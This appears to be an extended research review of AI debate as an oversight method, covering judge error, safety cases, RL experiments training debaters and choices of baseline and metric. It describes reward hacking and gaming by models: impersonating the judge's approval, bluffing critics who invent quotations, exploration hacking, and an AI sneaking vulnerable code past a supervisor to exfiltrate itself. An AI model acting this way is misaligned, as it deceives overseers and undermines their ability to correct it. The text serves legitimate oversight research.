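Protocol Y does better on both averages, but it teaches the model to lie on three questions out of ten. Protocol X could train a model that is always right, even though the judge is never more than 60% accurate.

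Protocol Y could even be a judge answering alone, who knows seven of the answers and is mistaken about the other three. Training a model to agree with that judge would reproduce the mistakes. If debate could raise the judge's accuracy on those three questions from 10% to 60%, it might be worth using even if it made the judge less accurate on the other seven. This is proponents' best reply to the null results, and measuring average accuracy can neither confirm nor refute it.

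One of the reply's two assumptions is that the model can tell the questions apart. If it had to choose between always telling the truth and always lying, Protocol Y would make it honest too, because honesty wins on average. This assumption seems reasonable, because a capable model can probably recognise many of the situations in which a judge is easy to fool.

The other assumption, that a judge can be wrong 40% of the time without being wrong in any consistent way, is harder to believe. Errors in real experiments tend to cluster. In the 2018 digit game, the successful lies were concentrated on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only the pixels that formed part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an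 8 would have had ink. The honest side still won most of the games, but a debater trained on that game could have learned when to claim an 8. Accuracy also varied widely between the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used. If the 29% accuracy on one of them reflects the story itself, a debater would have done better there by accusing the innocent suspect.

Researchers could look for this by repeating the debate on each question and counting the questions on which honesty wins more than half the debates. About a hundred debates per question would be enough for a judge like the one in Protocol X, since a debater with a 60% chance of winning each debate has about a 97% chance of winning more than half of them. For a set of 128 questions, that comes to 12,800 debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose something similar for future work, a worst-case ASD based on a protocol's lowest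 scores. They give the example of an AI that slips a single piece of vulnerable code past its supervisor and uses it to copy itself out of the developer's control.

### What a safety case has to assume

A positive margin would not be enough to argue that a real system is safe. A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm in a specific use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Their argument depends on the share of answers the model gets wrong after debate training has reached equilibrium. In the ten-question example, that share is zero for Protocol X and 30% for Protocol Y.

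The argument about incentives has to show that this share is small. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure that would examine every possible argument and counter-argument and ask a human to judge each line of reasoning, which would take far too many resources to run. They need the ideal procedure to reach true answers on most questions, and debate to give nearly the same answers with far fewer resources. Both could fail. Some of what a good researcher knows comes from experience and is hard to defend step by step, so a debater with the right answer might still lose. A dishonest debater might also define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, which a judge who sees only one part would miss.

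The kind of errors the judge makes also matters. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, as they would in Protocol X, but worry about systematic ones, such as those from human biases. They suggest measuring systematic error with trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where the answers are known, but accept that the results might not carry over to other subjects. They also don't know how much systematic error would be acceptable.

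Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give a reason to worry about rare judge errors too. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. When a learner is shown the answers directly and a small share of them are wrong, standard methods bring its error rate down to about that share. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning from debate verdicts can be much more fragile. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge errs *k* times. If *d* is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of debates, the learner could be wrong on about 10% of questions. These are worst cases in which the errors can fall anywhere, so they don't show that random errors would do the same damage, but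 they do mean that a low error rate is not enough by itself.

It is also hard to show that training has come close to the equilibrium. When further training brings little improvement, the debaters have probably settled, but they may have settled on a poor pair of strategies. Buhl and colleagues note that algorithms can efficiently solve a related class of games that are small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence, since debate is not such a game.

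Lechner and colleagues show, less encouragingly, that a winning honest strategy can exist without the debaters being able to learn it. In some of their examples, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

Even when training could reach an honest equilibrium, a debater may keep it from doing so. Suppose Bob could expose a lie that Alice often tells but avoids doing so, because winning that way would train both copies of the model to stop telling it. The lie keeps winning, and training appears to have converged. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues need evidence that it isn't happening. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob to beat her. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob was probably not holding much back. They say that nobody currently knows how to get robust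 guarantees of this kind, and they call this a major gap.

The model also has to stay honest after deployment. Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates on its answers and retraining it on the results, in a setting where a few bad answers can't do serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a finished system instead of managing its risks throughout its lifetime. Continued training partly answers this criticism, but it uses the same rewards as the original training. Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they note that exploration helps only when the reward is sound. If some kind of lie beats the truth, a model that explores more thoroughly is more likely to find it.

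## The trained model as the test: what reinforcement learning on debate produces

The incentive argument is a prediction about what training will do to a model, so the most direct way to check it is to train one. NYU's Alignment Research Group wanted to train debaters to see how models adapt to a debate objective and whether the protocol can withstand optimisation pressure. Prompted debates can't show either, because the models haven't been rewarded for winning. Much of the theory has a similar gap. Lechner and colleagues point out that earlier analyses studied debaters who already know how the judge decides, and left out how they would learn this.

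On this view, we should measure the model that training produces. Arcadia Alignment uses "proposer accuracy", the share of questions that the answering model gets right after optimisation, and ranks it above judge accuracy. The proposer can improve even if the judge doesn't, as long as the verdicts are informative on average. Suppose a harsh judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If three-quarters of the answers are right, only 39% of the judge's verdicts are correct, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right answer still gets four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training pushes the model towards right answers.

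In a post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only Alice's first answer from the debate at deployment. Bob's job is to make the reward accurate. They accept that he may lie to do it, like a defence lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. This is a narrower hope than that of Irving and colleagues, who in 2018 wanted both debaters to tell the truth.

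### A strong model and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated, as the judge. They chose a weaker judge to imitate a future in which developers use each generation of models to grade the next. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

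The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team trained on half of them and kept the other half for validation. It had all the right answers but used them only to measure results, because developers who could check every answer would have no need of a judge. The experiment compared four kinds of training:

- In the baseline, Alice solves the problem and the judge rules on the answer. This is ordinary RLAIF.
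- In two-turn debate, Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge rules.
- In three-turn debate, Alice also replies to Bob.
- In training on true labels, a program compares Alice's answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

Alice and Bob both reasoned privately first, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, even if her reasoning was poor. Bob's critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, with a penalty for going over.

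### Two points at the peak

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Two-turn debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True labels | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate gained 2.1 points over the baseline, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and training on true labels. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they say this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The 45% is also imprecise because only one run used true labels. It would be 37% if that run had peaked a point higher, and 57% if it had peaked a point lower.

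Debate's two-point gain is small, but it probably understates the practical difference. The table compares each run at its peak accuracy, which the team needed the true answers to find. In the baseline, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy peaked later and stayed near its peak for many more training steps. A developer without the true answers would see only the baseline's reward rising and would have no reason to stop training.

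Debate was slower partly because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and partly because only about half of each batch trained Alice. This makes it unclear how long debate's advantage lasts, since a model that changes more slowly also takes longer to find a judge's weak spots. A baseline run at the same low learning rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the opponent and how much from the lower learning rate.

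### Measuring the judge while the model trains

Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to track a judge during training, because a judge who accepts every answer is right as often as Alice is. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth using four counts. TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects, and FP the wrong answers it accepts:

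MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A judge who is always correct scores 1, one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and one who is always mistaken scores −1. Some invented figures, for 100 answers of which 75 are right, show what the measure picks up:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 75 | Wrong answers accepted, of 25 | Alice's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
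|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 10 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.47 |
| After Alice learns to charm the judge | 74 | 20 | 0.94 | 79% | 0.34 |
| Accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 1.00 | 75% | 0 |
| After Bob learns to bluff | 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 29% | 0.05 |

Between the first two rows, the judge's accuracy drops by a single point, while the MCC falls by more than a quarter. The last row shows hacking in the other direction, where the judge rejects nearly everything because the critic has learned to frighten it. (When a judge accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to call the result 0.)

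The MCC is closely related to the honesty margin. Let *h* be the share of right answers the judge accepts and *l* the share of wrong ones. If there are R right answers and W wrong ones, and the judge accepts A answers and rejects J, the formula becomes:

MCC = (h − l) × √((R × W) / (A × J))

In the first row, the judge accepts exactly as many answers as are right, so the square root is 1 and the MCC equals the margin, 87% minus 40%. A falling MCC therefore usually means that right answers have lost some of their advantage over wrong ones. But the MCC is an imperfect measure of the honesty margin, because Alice chooses which answer to give, as in open debate.

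Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

This best supports one of the proponents' replies to the null results, that experiments on untrained models miss something. The baseline's judge got worse as training went on, which no test at the start could have shown. There is weaker evidence that a judge becomes more accurate as the debaters improve. Alice got better at mathematics and Bob got better at winning, but the judge's MCC mostly held steady and did not rise.

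The results partly support the reply about incentives. Training with debate levelled off 2.6 points below training on true labels. It might have closed that gap if the judge had made only random errors, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why the gap remained.

One clue comes from a side experiment that froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the true answers. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, but improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them. Either way, a critic can correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge, which limits how much any debate can improve the reward.

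They also tested whether training had converged by pitting Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%. The two did not seem to be cycling through strategies, which is some evidence that training had converged, though not necessarily on good strategies.

### What the models learned to write

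In the baseline, Alice learned to include comments approving the solution, written as if by the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. Alice also wrote more authoritatively, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

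In one of the problems, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 is the first one typed in the afternoon, which gives 128 orders. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may type it at any point afterwards. The real judge accepted Alice's solution, which went on to include imagined reactions from a judge who found the count easy to follow and a Bob who could find no flaws, although the baseline has no Bob.

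*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related failure when models train on their own verdicts without a reference answer. Such training assumes that a model's verdict on an answer tracks whether the answer is correct, and Zhou finds that this assumption fails.

Reward hacking also spread to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. With true labels, the reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. The gap was much smaller when a judge gave the rewards, and training on only a fifth of the problems sharpened the contrast. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a few hackable tasks in a large training mix could have a disproportionate effect.

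Kenton and colleagues worry about more than lost accuracy. A coding model that earns reward by editing the tests meant to check its work may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. They see preventing such lessons as the main safety benefit of debate training, ahead of using debate on tasks specifically about honesty.

Under debate, Alice did not learn the impersonation trick, though some shortcuts remained. Bob learned two main kinds of criticism. One was pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. The other was quibbling over the problem's wording, such as whether its numbers had to be real, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

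In one example from a run with a 100-word limit, Alice minimised an expression by assuming that a certain value could occur. Bob replied that it could not, because the equation behind it would have only one real root and the problem needed three positive ones. The judge correctly ruled against Alice. This is roughly how debate should work, because a short objection identified the step that mattered, and the judge could check that step more easily than it could have solved the problem.

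Two other ways of helping the judge, without an opponent, did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions, it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and hacking began sooner. When Alice had to write solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster.

### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This judge can hardly solve the problems alone, so it has to rely on the debate. Its MCC held up best with three turns, less well with two, and worst with Alice alone, and the trained model's accuracy followed the same order. Adding the third turn recovered most of the accuracy lost to the handicap, whereas it had not helped the full judge in preliminary runs.

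In inference-only experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that removing the rebuttals barely changed the judge's verdicts, but in *When does debate help a weak judge* they declined to conclude that rebuttals have no value in training. Kenton and colleagues' training result suggests they were right to be careful, at least when the judge is weak.

The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the handicapped judge and two turns, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. With three turns, Alice answered in kind, with capital letters and accusations against Bob. The judge then paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's first answers improved. Kenton and colleagues tentatively count this in favour of extra turns, but say they had hoped for different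 behaviour in the later turns.

In these runs, the handicapped judge with three turns started at a lower MCC than the full judge with two, but both declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a lower starting point does slow learning. Inference-only experiments measure only the starting point, so they can't show how fast a judge deteriorates.

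### Models told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong final answer and to make the solution convincing enough to survive criticism. In some runs they also told Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict by defending Alice's wrong answers and attacking the right ones.

Accuracy began much lower than usual. Alice sometimes revealed her instructions, writing, for instance, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But training raised accuracy to a peak close to that of the ordinary runs, and by the end Alice was solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this was because solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Debate still outperformed the baseline in accuracy and in the judge's reliability.

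The recovery was not specific to debate, however, since it also happened in the baseline, where Alice had no opponent. With the handicapped judge, a misled start even delayed hacking in the baseline, because Alice spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction. The experiment shows that reward can override a conflicting instruction. A model that had acquired a goal of its own in earlier training might be much harder to change, which is why Kenton and colleagues call their test mild.

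Reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. The standard prompt told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that matter. Bob often conceded early in training but hardly ever did by the end. A Bob prompted only to give the strongest evidence against Alice ended up behaving the same way. When the researchers told Bob to mislead the handicapped judge, training did not stop Bob from inventing arithmetic errors. The judge kept believing them, although Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

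### Critics without a word limit

These results depended on Bob's word limit. In preliminary runs without it, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, exploiting the judge's preference for length, until Bob won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues warn that training on debate will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. Even at 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, though Alice's accuracy held steady.

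Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic held to that limit can't help the judge catch them. Short objections suit competition mathematics better than they would suit a long research plan. The limit might become a serious handicap on the tasks where developers most want to use debate. Those tasks also have no answer key that developers could use to check whether the limit is too tight or too loose.

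Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, training debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge and comparing debate with a single-player baseline and with training on true labels. As in the Gemini runs, the model's own answers became more accurate. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

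The two studies differ in ways that could explain the different outcomes. Kenton and colleagues note that the debater used by Wells and colleagues, a version of Qwen3, could already solve most of its training problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to artificially cut short the model's private reasoning. The Gemini problems were harder and left more to learn. The studies also set different limits on the critics, with the Qwen3 critic allowed several hundred words. Wells and colleagues showed only one random seed, so their accuracy gain is less certain than Kenton and colleagues' pooled figure.

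Together, the studies show that a critic can hack the judge without always ruining the model. If the judge turns harsh but still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the proposer keeps learning, which is probably what happened in the Qwen3 runs. If the critic wins nearly every time, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward and the proposer learns nothing useful, which fits the collapse in the Gemini runs without a word limit. The judge's accuracy would be low in both cases, so a developer couldn't use it to tell them apart, but could use the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

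### Does the critic need training?

Debate is meant to work because each side learns to exploit the other's mistakes. If a critic that never learns works just as well, most of the problems with Bob are avoidable. Arcadia Alignment tested this using best-of-N sampling on both players instead of full training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading the exchange, a weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be correct.

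The team could then imitate different amounts of optimisation without generating anything new. Suppose the proposer draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N* and submits the one with the highest score. The chance that it submits the solution ranked *r*, counting up from the worst, is:

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top-scoring one has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The critic chooses critiques the same way, but prefers those that lower the judge's score. The team worked out the critic's choices first, gave each solution the score it would get after those critiques, and then let the proposer choose. Proposer accuracy is the chance that the submitted solution is right.

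The 28 questions covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. When the proposer optimised against the judge alone, accuracy on the programming questions fell while its win rate rose, a small-scale example of reward hacking. Accuracy on the puzzles rose by 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming and proof questions. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

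Optimising the critic, however, made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic was about as useful as one choosing the best of ten critiques. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that extra critiques helped a lot when the team averaged the judge's scores over them, but much less when it picked the most damaging one. The gain therefore looks more like the effect of polling several reviewers than the effect of a contest.

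The average hid some variation. On five of the ten programming questions, better critics helped because they could find an input that made the program fail. On one question they did harm, because even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input and attacked the program anyway. With so few questions, Arcadia Alignment couldn't tell whether critic optimisation has a small effect or none.

Kenton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their training experiments. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues infer that training Bob together with Alice is essential. They give few details of these runs, so this evidence is weaker than their main result.

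Both findings could be true, because best-of-N sampling treats each question separately, whereas training lets Alice find one trick, such as speaking in the judge's voice, and use it on every problem. A fixed critic that misses the trick will keep missing it, but a critic that trains with Alice can learn to point it out. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limit of its method, and the near-universal impersonation of the judge in the baseline shows how much it can matter.

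### Training that barely moved the model

All of these experiments used simple exchanges of criticism and rebuttal. Theorists have designed more elaborate games to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a mistake in a long argument. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, a prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until someone can check the claim directly. In theory, a dishonest prover gains nothing if the estimator is well calibrated.

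In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game using questions about the long QuALITY stories. The prover and the estimator started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to improve its Brier score, and the prover every fifth round to increase its reward. They later tried models with three and eight billion parameters.

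Neither player learned what the theory predicts. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward remained negative or near zero. Its behaviour barely changed from the original model's, as measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story.

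Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can reward honesty without training being able to reach it, and they call this mismatch structural, not just a matter of scale. Lechner and colleagues proved that such gaps exist in principle, so the conclusion could well be right, but the experiment gives it little support. The prover barely changed, so it did not follow the incentives, good or bad, and a weak training signal would produce the same flat curves. The paper lists small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among its limitations, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds.

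A more informative test would begin with players that can already play the game. Guan and Hou propose something close to this. They would start with final claims that software can verify exactly, train the estimator on a fixed set of well-formed claims until it was calibrated, and only afterwards let the two models learn against each other. If the prover then began winning with false claims, that would be evidence against the incentives.

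## Which baseline and which score make a fair comparison

Researchers have compared debate with different baselines and scored judges' verdicts in different ways. These two choices can determine whether debate looks like a success or a failure on the same transcripts.

### A consultant who must argue and one who chooses

Debate beats assigned consultancy more often than it beats any other baseline. A judge who always trusted the consultant would be right only 50% of the time, because in half the sessions the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore gave little weight to debate's lead over assigned consultancy.

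Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses which answer to defend. Roger's version is also a training method. The model picks an answer and justifies it, a less expert judge says how likely the answer is to be right, and that probability becomes the model's reward. After training, the user takes the answer the model picks. The method depends on the best case for the right answer persuading the judge more than the best case for the wrong one. When it does, arguing for the right answer earns the most reward, even for a model that would rather mislead.

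In one of Roger's toy examples, a consultant that chooses which side to argue beats debate. Arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary so much that the honest debater wins barely more than half the time. A consultant that can't predict this variation still does best by always arguing for the truth, so it always chooses the right side. Proponents of debate use the same reasoning when they say that a noisy judge can train an honest model, but the consultant in Roger's example has no opponent.

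But the example compares a trained model's choice with a judge's verdict. Julian Michael, whose team introduced the consultancy baseline, replied that a model trained on debate would also learn to choose the answer most likely to win. He therefore thought open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Roger agreed that debate has the same benefit when used as a training reward, and accepted assigned consultancy as a baseline for researchers who are trying to get debate to work.

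Michael also defended the even split. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it scores 90% without supervising anything, as under OpenTrust, and a better protocol can improve on that by at most ten points. Starting from 50% makes it easier to see how much information a protocol adds. Michael also expected supervisors to concentrate on the cases where a model goes wrong, which would bring the split back towards even.

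Another debate researcher questioned Roger's condition, arguing that a consultant could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two arguments and side with one. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very smart AIs, but thought only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter. Roger gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY.

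The 2026 training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues comes closest to that test, though it used mathematics. Its baseline, with Alice alone, is effectively open consultancy, so debate's better results are some evidence against Roger's prediction.

Open consultancy also resembles how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. A developer who wants to know whether debate would improve on current practice needs to compare it with open consultancy. Assigned consultancy is more useful for testing whether a judge can tell when the model is wrong, because it gives the judge many wrong answers to catch.

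### Letting the model choose in the 2024 experiments

Kenton and colleagues made the open comparison without generating new transcripts. They had already run consultancy on both answers to every question, so they looked up which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly and kept only the sessions in which the consultant defended that answer. For open debate, they reused their debates and labelled the debater defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side. The model's choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images.

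Because the judge read the same debates, open debate was almost exactly as accurate as ordinary debate, so the result changed only because the baseline did. Open consultancy beat debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equal with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge, and open consultancy was ahead with weaker judges.

The first published version understated judges' accuracy in open consultancy because of a bug. The code picked the consultant's side using the weak judge's answer to the question instead of the consultant's own. Kenton and colleagues found the bug after Roger asked why judges scored lower than they would have by simply trusting the consultant, and they corrected the plots in July 2024.

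Judges in open debate caught far more of the model's wrong choices but rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Average accuracy hides this trade-off because it combines the judges' error rates on right and wrong choices, weighting each by how often the model makes that kind of choice. When the model is right 88% of the time, a protocol that rejects one more percentage point of the right choices has to catch 7.3 more points of the wrong ones to keep the same accuracy. The figure is 5.3 points when the model is right 84% of the time, and 2.4 at 71%. This weighting may be why open consultancy's lead was clearest on the hidden-text tasks.

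The model's wrong choices also tend to be on harder questions, which is probably why judges caught them less often than wrong answers the experimenter assigned.

The experiment also can't settle the argument with Roger, who most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would start arguing for answers it thought were wrong. The model's "choice" was its sincere answer to the question, so it had no chance to pick whichever side would be easier to argue convincingly.

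### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Kenton and colleagues suggest that it matters most for training that the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, which favours open debate. Elasky and colleagues agree, because rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

That argument is weaker than it looks because many reinforcement learning methods compare each reward with the model's average, so a reward of zero for a right answer pushes the model away from that answer. Suppose a strict judge accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a lenient judge accepts 95% and 45%. Under both judges, a right answer is 50 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the incentive to be right is equally strong.

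A better reason to worry more about wrong answers that the judge accepts is that most questions have a few right answers and an enormous number of wrong ones. A model in training therefore has many chances to find a kind of wrong answer that the judge always accepts, even if the judge accepts few wrong answers on average.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal designed their 2026 experiments with open consultancy as the baseline. Their critic is free to agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend something it thinks is false. The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge* covers eight combinations of models and subject, including mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in five of them. The scores below are macro-F1, on which a perfect judge gets 1:

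| Debater and judge | Task | Debate | Open consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | maths | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | maths | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
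| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | maths | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

The first five rows are debate's gains over consultancy. In the last column, the judge sees the proposer's answer and no speeches, which Elasky and colleagues call the closest match to ordinary grading by a model. Debate beats this baseline by more than a point in four of the eight rows. On maths, all three judges did worse after the consultant defended its answer than they did with the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy there but ties with the answer alone. The larger Qwen pair's lead on maths shrinks from 15.5 points over consultancy to 4.9 over the answer alone.

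A change of prompt or judge moved the baseline too. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through its own check. Elasky and colleagues repeated the larger Qwen pair's code comparison with a simpler prompt, with a stronger judge, and with both:

| Judge and prompt | Debate | Open consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.833 | 0.692 | 14.0 points |
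| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.847 | 0.774 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.837 | 0.805 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.839 | 0.820 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scored nearly the same every time, and its lead depended almost entirely on how well the judge did without a critic. The stronger judge is the same model as the debaters, so a smaller lead with that judge is expected if debate mainly helps weak judges. The effect of the prompt is a bigger problem for the comparison, because about half of the original 14-point lead came from instructions that made the consultancy judge worse. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate, but the simpler prompt isn't neutral either, since it lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in all four formats.

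Measurements support the two conditions for debate to help, that the critic must classify answers better than the judge and that the judge must check the critic's claims. The critic's lead over a judge who sees only the answer predicts where debate helps. The gap between debaters' ability to check answers and their ability to solve problems doesn't, because debaters in every pair were better at checking (76–91% accuracy) than at solving the problems alone (60–74%). The gpt-oss judge made its own check in 82% of its correct verdicts on code after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. For the larger Qwen pair, the figures were 99% and 98%.

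The update complicates the second condition. In the first study's three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. On the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that the judge is probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, even though it is instructed to verify the solution independently. Some of the drop may be because the questions a critic gets wrong are harder.

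If judges mostly follow the critic, the critic's own verdict is another baseline that debate ought to beat. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict directly, so the judge is needed only when the developer doesn't trust the critic. A judge that copies the critic adds very little in that case.

In the first study's successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of questions.

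### Scoring a judge who agrees too often

The choice of macro-F1 drew an objection from Michael in the comments on the post. Using the same four counts as the MCC (TP and FN for right answers accepted and rejected, TN and FP for wrong answers rejected and accepted), the scores are:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
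- Macro-F1 = the average of the two F1 scores
- Youden's J = TP / (TP + FN) − FP / (TN + FP)

Youden's J is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same subtraction as the honesty margin. Some invented judges, each ruling on 100 answers of which 60 are right, show how the scores differ:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, of 60 | Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
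|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 20 | 50% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 57 | 28 | 69% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Sceptical | 45 | 16 | 69% | 0.68 | 0.35 |

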